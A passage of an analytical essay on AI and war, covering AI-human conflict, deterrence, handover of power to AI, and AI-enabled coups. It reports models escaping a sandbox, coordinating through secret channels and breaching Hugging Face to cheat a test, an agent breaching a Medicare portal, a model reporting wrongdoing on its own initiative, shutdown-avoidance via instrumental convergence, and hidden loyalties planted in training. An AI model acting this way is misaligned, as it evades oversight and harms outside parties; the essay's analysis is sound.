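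Goldstein thinks there is a wide range of AI abilities at which neither humans nor AIs could win easily, though a reader of his introduction disagrees. How long AI stays in that range depends on how fast it improves. Suppose a contest is possible while the AIs' military strength is between a tenth of humanity's and ten times as great. Crossing that range takes a hundredfold increase, or nearly seven doublings, which would take nearly seven years if their strength doubled every year and nearly seven months if it doubled every month. Military strength would probably grow more slowly than skill at intellectual work, because it also depends on factories, robots and power stations. This makes a prolonged fight more plausible than it would be if intelligence alone decided wars.

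### Whether a capable AI would want to fight

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but repeated that most predictions of doom are "preposterous", starting with the story of a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker has long objected that such stories confuse intelligence with ambition. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that humans evolved in competition with one another, so their intelligence came with a desire for dominance, but engineers can build an intelligent machine without that desire. Readers discussing the 2022 debate *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote his dismissal of the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

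Even an AI that wanted more resources would have easier ways to get them than exterminating humanity. It could trade, persuade, hire people or make itself too useful to switch off. An attempt to kill everyone might fail and lead people to destroy it, and success would kill the workers who make its chips and generate its electricity. Hollis Robbins's satirical summary of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), reports that Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. The point about easier options is close to Fearon's starting point, that some settlement usually leaves both sides better off than a war.

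Pinker also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that a system with enough of it could do anything. He argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. These limits would seriously hinder any plan to kill everyone at once. Like the disarming nuclear strike that Fearon considers, such an attack would have to succeed the first time without a full rehearsal. Testing the weapons might also reveal the plan.

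Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that his case needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence, by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and models will at some point surpass people. He cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and notes that AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures on simple sums, and that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

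Alexander has the better argument about capability, because AI has repeatedly passed limits that sceptics thought would hold. But an AI could be far better than people at mathematics without wanting to harm anyone. According to Robbins's summary, Alexander answers that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended.

Pinker's critics and Goldstein also use an argument called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, controls more resources and prevents others from changing its goal. An AI might therefore resist people without wanting power for its own sake, just as a traveller who doesn't care about money still needs some to buy a ticket. This is a good reply to the claim that only a domineering machine would be dangerous. It is less convincing for a system with a modest task and a deadline, which would gain little by taking over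 the world. The argument explains why an AI might compete with people, but the competition would become violent only if force worked better than the alternatives.

AI systems' dependence on human workers also protects people only temporarily. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand power to the machines, and the AI in *AI 2027* attacks only after it has its own factories. Pinker's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while machines cannot maintain themselves. After that, human safety would depend much more on the machines' goals.

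Several years earlier, Pinker had made the broader complaint that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another" (reproduced in the blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). This is a fair criticism of a story as detailed as *AI 2027*, since every extra detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. It is a weaker criticism of the general claim that superintelligence could be disastrous, because many different chains of events could lead to disaster.

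### Deterrence and civilian control

In *We're all going to die?* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that people could deter an AI that had dangerous aims in the way nuclear powers deter one another. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state having people and cities that its enemy could destroy. A misaligned AI has no population, territory or industrial base to lose, and no voters who would punish it for a failed war.

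People could try to deter an AI by threatening to switch it off. Gunitsky argues that this would work only if the AI expected the punishment and valued its own survival, and that an AI that could quickly copy itself to another server might have little to fear. But by the logic of instrumental convergence, even an AI with no survival instinct would want to avoid shutdown if it had a long-term goal, because it could no longer pursue that goal. Making the threat believable is the harder problem, since people would have to find every copy of the AI and might depend on it too heavily to turn it off.

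Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AIs some of the collateral that Gunitsky says they lack, because a court could seize their property. An AI state in Antarctica would provide even more, including data centres that an enemy could bomb, but it would also give the AIs a base from which to fight.

Gunitsky thinks civilian control of the military is a better comparison. A government gives its army the power to defeat enemies, and the army could use that power to overthrow the government. In the theory Gunitsky draws on, soldiers' obedience depends on whether they expect the government to detect and punish disobedience. Dictators who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide command and restrict communication between units. These measures make the rulers safer but their armies less effective. Gunitsky sees the same trade-off in AI safety measures such as a sandbox,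 a closed environment that limits what a model can reach.

The comparison is useful because it concerns a servant inside the state, while deterrence assumes an enemy outside it. It also suggests measures such as having separately developed systems check one another, so that no single model controls everything. And it helps explain why a race is dangerous, since a government or company that restricts its AI may fall behind one that does not.

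But Gunitsky's own objection partly applies to the comparison with armies too. If obedience depends on the fear of punishment, an AI that cannot be punished is as hard to command as it is to deter. Soldiers also have families among the civilians they serve, and officers planning a coup have to worry that their troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Copies of one model might all go along with a coup. The measures most likely to carry over from armies to AI are those that limit what a system can do and reveal what it is doing, because they work whether or not it fears punishment.

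### What real systems have done

According to Gunitsky, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026, communicated through secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to cheat on a test of their abilities.

The incident shows that models can get past some of the barriers meant to contain them, coordinate with one another and damage an outside organisation, all without being told to. An AI would need these abilities in a conflict with people. But the models were apparently trying to get a better result on a test. Nothing in Gunitsky's account suggests that they were trying to hurt Hugging Face or gain lasting power, and breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than killing someone.

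This is not entirely reassuring, because Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require malice either. The models treated another company's security as an obstacle to a goal, and a much more capable system might treat people's safety the same way. But the incident cannot show that a system would go that far, or that it would keep fighting once people tried to stop it. A model would provide stronger evidence of hostile aims if it repeatedly gave up an easy reward to gain control it could use later, or kept working against its operators after its task had ended, but Gunitsky's account of the July incident describes neither behavior.

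Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes a more sceptical view of a different case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a godlike machine is making it worse. Better computer security would help against both dangers, because an AI that cannot break into other systems is less likely to cause an ordinary data breach and would find it harder to escape or acquire resources for a war.

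## Would people resist a handover of power to AI by force?

Some people who fear that AI will seize power would willingly give it power once they had good reason to trust it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry see such a handover as one of the better outcomes still available. She finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play. People who had never agreed to be ruled by AI might put up with it or fight.

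### What Plan A would hand over

The most concrete proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors. The project's earlier *AI 2027* predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" instead, but stresses that it is not predicting that governments will adopt it. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

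Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives his own account of the handover in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on making AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once people are very certain that this has succeeded, AI systems receive what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while humans keep the "policy layer". An American president or Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence comes only after this, and Alexander would wait until 2100 for it if the AI systems advised him to.

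Most of the consent comes from two governments. Other countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander writes that including them isn't strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI. He also writes that "we" will decide to give up control of nuclear weapons when "we" are certain, without explaining who "we" are.

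In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a long interview with him, Kokotajlo emphasises keeping the process reversible. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the handover, because if presidents could take the missiles back at will, one who was planning a coup could do so too. The handover would be permanent, though, if nobody could take them back. A country might let its legislature and courts reclaim the missiles by acting together, but this would work only if the AI obeyed them.

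### Torres's argument

In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks that an attempt to hand power to AI could start a war. Torres's first premise is that almost none of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people want superintelligence or any other digital successor to take over. Supporters sometimes reply that people would change their minds if they understood what was being offered, which Torres considers highly dubious. The second premise is that the plan's advocates have not thought deeply about how the world would move from human to AI rule. Torres presents this as a hypothesis about what might happen and advocates no response beyond "debate and persuasion".

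People put up with many governments they dislike, so unpopularity alone would not produce a war. Opponents who expected AI rule to be permanent would have more reason to fight, because they would have to stop it before it began. This is why de Garis's Terrans strike first. No promise about how the AI would treat them afterwards could fully reassure them, because they could not enforce it. They would have less reason to hurry if people could really reverse the handover.

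Torres also writes that the plan gives AI systems all the power, whereas Alexander leaves policy to humans. This difference is smaller than it looks, because whoever has the final say over a country's weapons can decide whether its people may reverse any other decision.

The second premise is unfair to most of *AI 2040*, which describes events year by year and has more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as inspecting data centres and finding hidden chips. The project estimates, for example, that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) also acknowledged in *Plan A* that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" and listed subjects for further research.

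But nearly all this work concerns how each government could trust the other. On domestic politics, the scenario assumes much of what Torres doubts. Alexander explains that its America makes only good choices, while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. He says the AI Futures Project hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade American voters to support ambitious policies. A reader commenting on the project's announcement admired the detail but thought the politics needed more elaborate treatment, and asked why a government that feared the AI companies, in a country that disliked them, wouldn't take them over. Torres is therefore right about the part of the transition that matters most here, which is how a government would persuade its own citizens to accept the handover, and what it would do if they refused.

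### How many people object

Polls show that unease about AI is widespread but far from unanimous. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably explains some of the variation. In a September poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half of voters said the same.

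People who want AI to slow down may still want superintelligence eventually, so questions about superintelligence itself are more useful. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. A year later, over half of American voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

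The 64 per cent includes people who would accept superintelligence once someone had shown it to be safe. *AI 2040* also proposes delaying it until then, so some of these respondents may agree with the plan Torres expects them to resist. The survey closest to Torres's claim is by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures AI developers hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) concludes from the results that Americans do not find these visions of utopia desirable.

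All these polls covered Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population and unusually wary of AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that 83 per cent of people surveyed in China thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and liking AI products does not imply wanting an AI to control nuclear missiles. Still, a plan that depends on both countries might meet much less opposition in China than in the United States. Torres's figure is an exaggeration, though most people in most countries may well reject a permanent handover if asked plainly.

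### From disapproval to violence

Suppose 64 per cent of America's roughly 270 million adults, or about 173 million people, objected to a handover. If one objector in a million turned to violence, there would be about 170 attackers, enough for a frightening series of crimes. If one in a thousand did, there would be about 170,000 fighters, enough for a civil war. Raising the share who object from 64 to 95 per cent would increase either number by only about half. The risk of war therefore depends much less on how many people object than on what share of them would turn to violence, which polls seldom measure.

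Even knowing how willing each person was to act might not be enough to predict whether people would resist. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, the next will riot if one other person does, the next if two others do, and so on. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon everyone is rioting. But if the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey.

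The Luddite risings are the best-known precedent for violence against new machines. From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machinery that they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Guards and soldiers shot several attackers at mills, Luddites murdered a mill owner, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The worst violence ended within two years, although some raids continued until 1816. A few dozen people died, probably more of them by hanging than in the fighting.

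That is far below a thousand deaths in a year, even though most of these workers could neither vote nor legally form a trade union. But the Luddites wanted to protect particular trades in a few counties, while a handover would affect everyone. Workers who lost one trade could also sometimes find another. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that in the riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, there was more unrest where there were more machines, but less where labourers had other work. In *AI 2040*, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so few people could find another job.

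Some AI researchers expect anger on this scale. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks AI will make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Teslo quotes Lin as saying that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI".

Research on civil wars suggests that anger is common but rarely leads to rebellion. In 2003 James Fearon and David Laitin examined civil wars between 1945 and 1999 that killed at least 1,000 people. They found that poverty, weak government and mountainous terrain predicted where wars broke out better than their measures of grievance did. By that reasoning, an insurgency is unlikely in a rich country with effective police, however unpopular its AI policy. Other researchers thought these measures were too crude. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found in 2010 that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel when the state excluded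 them from power, especially if they had lost it recently.

A handover would exclude everyone from at least part of government, and their loss of power would be recent. This is probably the best evidence for Torres's conclusion. But the groups in that study often had leaders, a shared identity and a territory. Opponents of AI rule would have to build most of this from nothing, and some of them would distrust each other more than they distrust AI.

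### Attacks on AI companies and their staff

A few opponents of AI have already threatened or used violence. *Wired* reported that in November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police and the AI companies.

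On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside the company's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to news reports of the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum he had joined, condemned the attack.

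Earlier that week, someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a new data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Neither attacker seems to have been resisting government by AI, since the Indianapolis dispute was over a local building project and the document in the Altman case was about extinction. If the allegations in the Altman case are true, though, at least one person took the danger of extinction as a reason to kill, as de Garis predicted some would.

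These attacks are too few to show a trend, and organised opponents have worked to prevent more. Much of the visible opposition has been peaceful. Protesters demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference in September (photograph published by Hendrix) and marched through London in November (photograph in Daly, 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*). As long as people can protest, sue and vote, most have better options than violence. That could change if governments kept ignoring them, or if a handover was about to leave them unable to change the decision.

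### Why a handover might meet little resistance

People might hand over power gradually, without there ever being a day on which it happens. In *AI 2027*, for example, an army of superintelligences obeys a human oversight committee, so people are formally in control, but the AIs make almost all the important decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls this a "decision-handoff". Officials could reach that position by repeatedly accepting good advice from AIs. Opponents would then have no treaty to block and no date by which to act, and by the time they noticed, the government might be unable to work without AI.

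Several prominent figures in AI reject the idea of a planned handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports denials or objections from the safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's denial and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Even sincere denials would not rule out a handover. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed. The best way Mowshowitz knows to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence.

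A handover could also become popular. Today's polls measure opinion of a technology that people associate with lost jobs and rich companies. If AI had cured their parents' cancers and kept the peace for ten years, some would trust it more than they trust politicians. Plan A would also pay them a "citizen's dividend", which in Astral Codex Ten's summary rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Few people with that income would risk it, and their lives, in a rebellion.

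The dividend would not satisfy everyone. People have fought over religion and national independence when submission would have made them richer, and someone who considers rule by machines humiliating might refuse any amount. Others might worry that the payments would stop, since people whose work nobody needs could not enforce them by striking and would have little power to insist on being paid. Some might prefer to resist while their work was still needed.

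Scattered citizens find it hard to start a war, but governments and armies already have weapons and a chain of command. Seven American states seceded in the winter of 1860–61, before Abraham Lincoln took office, largely because their leaders feared what his government would eventually do about slavery. They had legislatures and militias, and the civil war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. A handover could similarly divide a country if some regions or generals refused to recognise the AI's authority. Plan A would also give little say to Russia, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

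## Could rulers use AI to seize power or put down a population?

A government's weapons and chain of command are useful only while people carry out its orders. Someone has to drive the armoured vehicles, read the informers' reports, guard the prisons and fire on the crowd, and any of these people can refuse or do the job badly. Coup plotters have the same problem. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. If AI could do these jobs, a ruler or a plotter would need far fewer willing people.

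### How refusal brings governments down

During a coup or an uprising, soldiers often care less about which side is right than about which will win, because backing the loser can mean prison or death. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI might weaken civilian control of armed forces, draws on Naunihal Singh's research into how soldiers choose sides. Units are more likely to obey whoever seems to be in control and likely to win support, which is why plotters try to seize the television station early.

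President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lost control of his army in four days in February 1986. He had claimed victory in a fraudulent election, and his government had discovered a coup plot by officers close to the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile. Enrile and General Fidel Ramos took refuge in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers, whom Marcos's forces could easily have crushed. The archbishop asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the road outside. Marines in armoured vehicles turned back when they met the crowd. Helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. Marcos fled on 25 February.

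Soldiers' refusal to shoot protesters does not always lead to democracy. In October 2025 an army unit in Madagascar told other soldiers to disobey orders to shoot. The president fled, and a colonel from the unit took power.

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, they estimated that large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Such defections occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. The other campaigns succeeded without them, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989, when civilian officials abandoned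 the government but the army did not.

Later researchers have criticized the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Governments crush some movements so early that nobody records them. Stephan and Chenoweth considered this bias the main limitation of their study. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) added omitted cases, some from the nineteenth century, and found that 48 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found that it misreported some results and that others did not hold after modest changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth has reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the decade after 2010.

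These criticisms matter less for the role of soldiers, since soldiers can desert a government facing either kind of campaign. But they may desert because the government is already losing, in which case the defections are partly a result of its weakness. The fourfold figure therefore probably exaggerates how much safer a ruler would be with forces that could not refuse orders.

### Coups that need few people

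*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could replace the willing helpers that coup plotters would otherwise need. These plotters include heads of state, military officers and executives of AI companies. Davidson discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A president could openly order the armed forces to use robots and software that obey him personally, perhaps claiming that an emergency leaves no time for the usual chain of command. He would need many machines able to do most of what soldiers and officials do, and a legislature and officers who let him put the machines under his personal control. Drones can already kill people, but they cannot yet search a city house by house or run a prison. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules that require AI to obey the law and refuse to help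 with a coup, and that bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage one. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several companies. A leader who controlled the courts could change what counts as lawful, so limiting how much military AI one person commands is probably a stronger safeguard than requiring AI to obey the law.

Hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. An AI system might pass every test and serve its users well for years while secretly favouring whoever had tampered with its training. The plotter would need access to that training and a way to deceive colleagues and inspectors. Once AI systems build their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models, including some that armies use. Corrupting part of an army could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stood aside.

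Under the proposed safeguard, independent experts would inspect models, training data and code, and companies would adopt security measures that even their own executives cannot override. Such inspections can work. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three did. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and could not examine its training data or internal workings. The result is encouraging only if inspectors get full access, and these teams knew there was something to find.

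A small group could also gain an advantage by being the only people with access to the strongest system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased model, without restrictions, to gather power. They might have it plan strategy, break into government networks or design weapons. They would need a large lead over other developers, enough computing power to run many copies of the model, and enough time in secret to turn its skill at intellectual work into control of a country.

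*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups and disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Sharing also gives more people a chance to steal or misuse the system, which is the danger Joy feared from small groups. Giving access to legislators, courts and outside auditors would reduce the danger of a coup without making the system available to everyone.

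Several of these safeguards resemble counterbalancing, the political science term for the divided command that Gunitsky describes. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the digital version works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose the army, the police and the courts use models from three different companies, but all three models run in one firm's data centres. Whoever controls the data centres can stop all three models. A ruler who replaces unreliable generals with software likewise comes to depend on the people who supply and maintain it.

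### States that no longer need their people

A leader may not need a coup. In recent decades, elected leaders have more often weakened democracy in small steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose power even if nobody planned it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat people fairly well partly because states need them. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, work and military service, and this has encouraged them to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and so cannot do too much harm to the groups they come from. If AI produced most of the wealth, taxes would come from AI companies. If it also ran government offices and the security forces, a government that ignored its citizens would lose much less. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate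 anyway, because AI would save money and a country that refused might fall behind its rivals.

Voting might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. Protest would become less effective because the state would need less cooperation and might predict unrest and stop it early. Redistributing AI profits would keep people fed but make them even more dependent on the state.

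Their main historical analogy is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. Several oil monarchies fit this description, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Their argument also fits pensioners poorly. Most pensioners no longer work and none are likely to be conscripted, yet politicians court them because they vote.

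Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among younger people whom the state does need, and that even oil states need human police. No country has yet governed a population it didn't need at all. Still, Norway and the pensioners suggest that established democratic institutions could outlast the state's dependence on its people, which helped create them, at least for a while. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. A general strike, a revolt or a war could interrupt that progress.

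### More violence or more submission

The bargaining model suggests that a ruler who no longer needed soldiers would face fewer revolts. Using the numbers from the first bargaining example, people with a 0.4 chance of winning a revolt can expect to gain 30 from it, so the ruler has to leave them at least that much to prevent one. If AI cuts their chance to 0.05, the expected value of a revolt falls to −5, and they will submit even if they get nothing. The result would be peaceful, but it could be the worst tyranny in history. During the transition, however, people who saw their chance of winning disappearing would have reason to revolt before it fell further.

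The Arab uprisings of 2011 offer a rough test of the idea that loyal forces reduce deaths. Bahrain's monarchy, which had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, called in Saudi and Emirati forces and crushed the main protests within weeks. An independent commission counted 35 deaths in that period. In Libya and Syria, parts of the army defected while others kept fighting for the government. Thousands died in Libya's war and hundreds of thousands in Syria's. The countries differed in many other ways, including how far foreign powers intervened, but civil war is more likely when armed forces split than when nearly all of them take the same side.

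AI could make such splits rarer. Suppose a crackdown needs 100 units, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all obey is then about 1 in 38,000. If copies of one model control all the units and the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, they will probably all obey or all refuse, and the chance that all obey is about 90 per cent. Human units influence one another, so the real contrast would be smaller. Models from several companies might behave more like human units, with some obeying and others refusing. Buying from several suppliers would therefore make tyranny less likely but could make civil war more likely. A half-automated army might carry the same risk if its machines obeyed while its officers mutinied.

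Submission would not guarantee people's safety either. A ruler who had replaced workers and taxpayers with AI would no longer lose labour and revenue when they died. Rulers' dependence on their people has never reliably protected them. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in the 1970s while relying on their labour to grow rice. But the Khmer Rouge still had to find people willing to kill, which a future ruler with AI might not need to do. AI-backed rule would probably mean fewer uprisings but a greater danger of massacre if a ruler wanted one.

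### Surveillance, weapons and the dispute over Claude

Governments already use AI to watch their citizens. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke its dress rules. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that US immigration officers were using a phone app that identifies people from a picture of their face. These tools let each officer do more, but governments still need officers to make arrests.

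Surveillance can also fail to frighten people. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. That June, perhaps 100,000 or more people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not take action against attendees. The cameras could identify marchers, but officials still had to decide whether to punish a crowd that size.

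Weapons have become more autonomous mainly on battlefields. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 on Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last part of their flight, after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. She found that self-steering raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A person usually still chooses the target. Such drones could help a ruler attack rebels in the open, but governing a hostile city is much harder.

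Companies that supply AI have sometimes objected to how governments use it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had reportedly already moved the data, which shows how easily a customer may escape one supplier's rules.

A larger dispute began in January 2026, when Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth demanded that Amodei accept the new wording within three days, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In early March,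 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

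The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can punish a supplier for keeping limits that might matter in a coup. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and the dispute is not evidence that anyone there planned to turn Claude against Americans. Better models could remove one of Anthropic's two objections. The company told the public that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, whereas it opposes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

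The appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. A model that refused to take part in a coup would similarly have to stop following its commander's orders. Armies already ask soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones, and soldiers sometimes judge wrongly. A mistaken refusal by a widely used model could affect many units at once, so commanders have a legitimate reason to want limits they can test in advance.

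### AI on the citizens' side

Citizens can use AI too. In September 2025, after protests brought down Nepal's government, young activists used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead the country, and held an online vote. They used ordinary software, but AI could help a much larger movement summarise thousands of messages, translate between languages and find legal advice for people under arrest. A government could respond by creating convincing fake activists or shutting down the internet. Protesters who ran small models on their own computers could keep some of these benefits during a shutdown.

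AI might also make plots harder to hide. Auditors could use it to compare military purchases, computer logs and troop movements, and notice that someone was collecting drones without authority. A model the plotters used might also report them. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about apparent serious wrongdoing when it had the means and had been told to act boldly. But a model that reports people on its own initiative will sometimes report innocent people, and when political tensions are high, a false report of a coup could provoke a real one. It would be safer to send such warnings to a court or legislative committee that could check them.

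AI models could refuse orders more dependably than soldiers. A soldier who disobeys alone may be shot or put his family in danger, so each waits for others to act first. Copies of a model don't face these threats. If most officials relied on models that would not draft illegal detention orders or direct fire at peaceful crowds, a would-be dictator would need to rebuild much of the state's software before acting. But developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many capable models, and a government with enough skilled engineers can retrain such a model to obey. Refusal built into commercial models would therefore hinder a plotter who must act quickly much more than an established dictatorship with its own engineers and data centres.

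## Would war end once superintelligence existed?

Much of the violence considered so far would come from fear of what superintelligence was about to bring. Once it had arrived, some causes of war might disappear. Rendall and colleagues suggest that faster growth could ease tensions between states, and that scarcity could largely vanish as a source of conflict. AI could also monitor arms agreements, make promises binding and avoid some of the errors that lead people into war. A singleton could also prevent war because it would have no rivals.

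### Enough for everyone

When two states divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler asks what would happen if AI made the stock a thousand times larger. He argues that each side would then care much more about getting a substantial share than about getting the largest one. Growth on that scale would have to come quickly to influence today's leaders. At 3.5 per cent a year, which Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, it would take about 200 years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI is likely to pack a century of technological progress into a decade unless people agree to slow it down.

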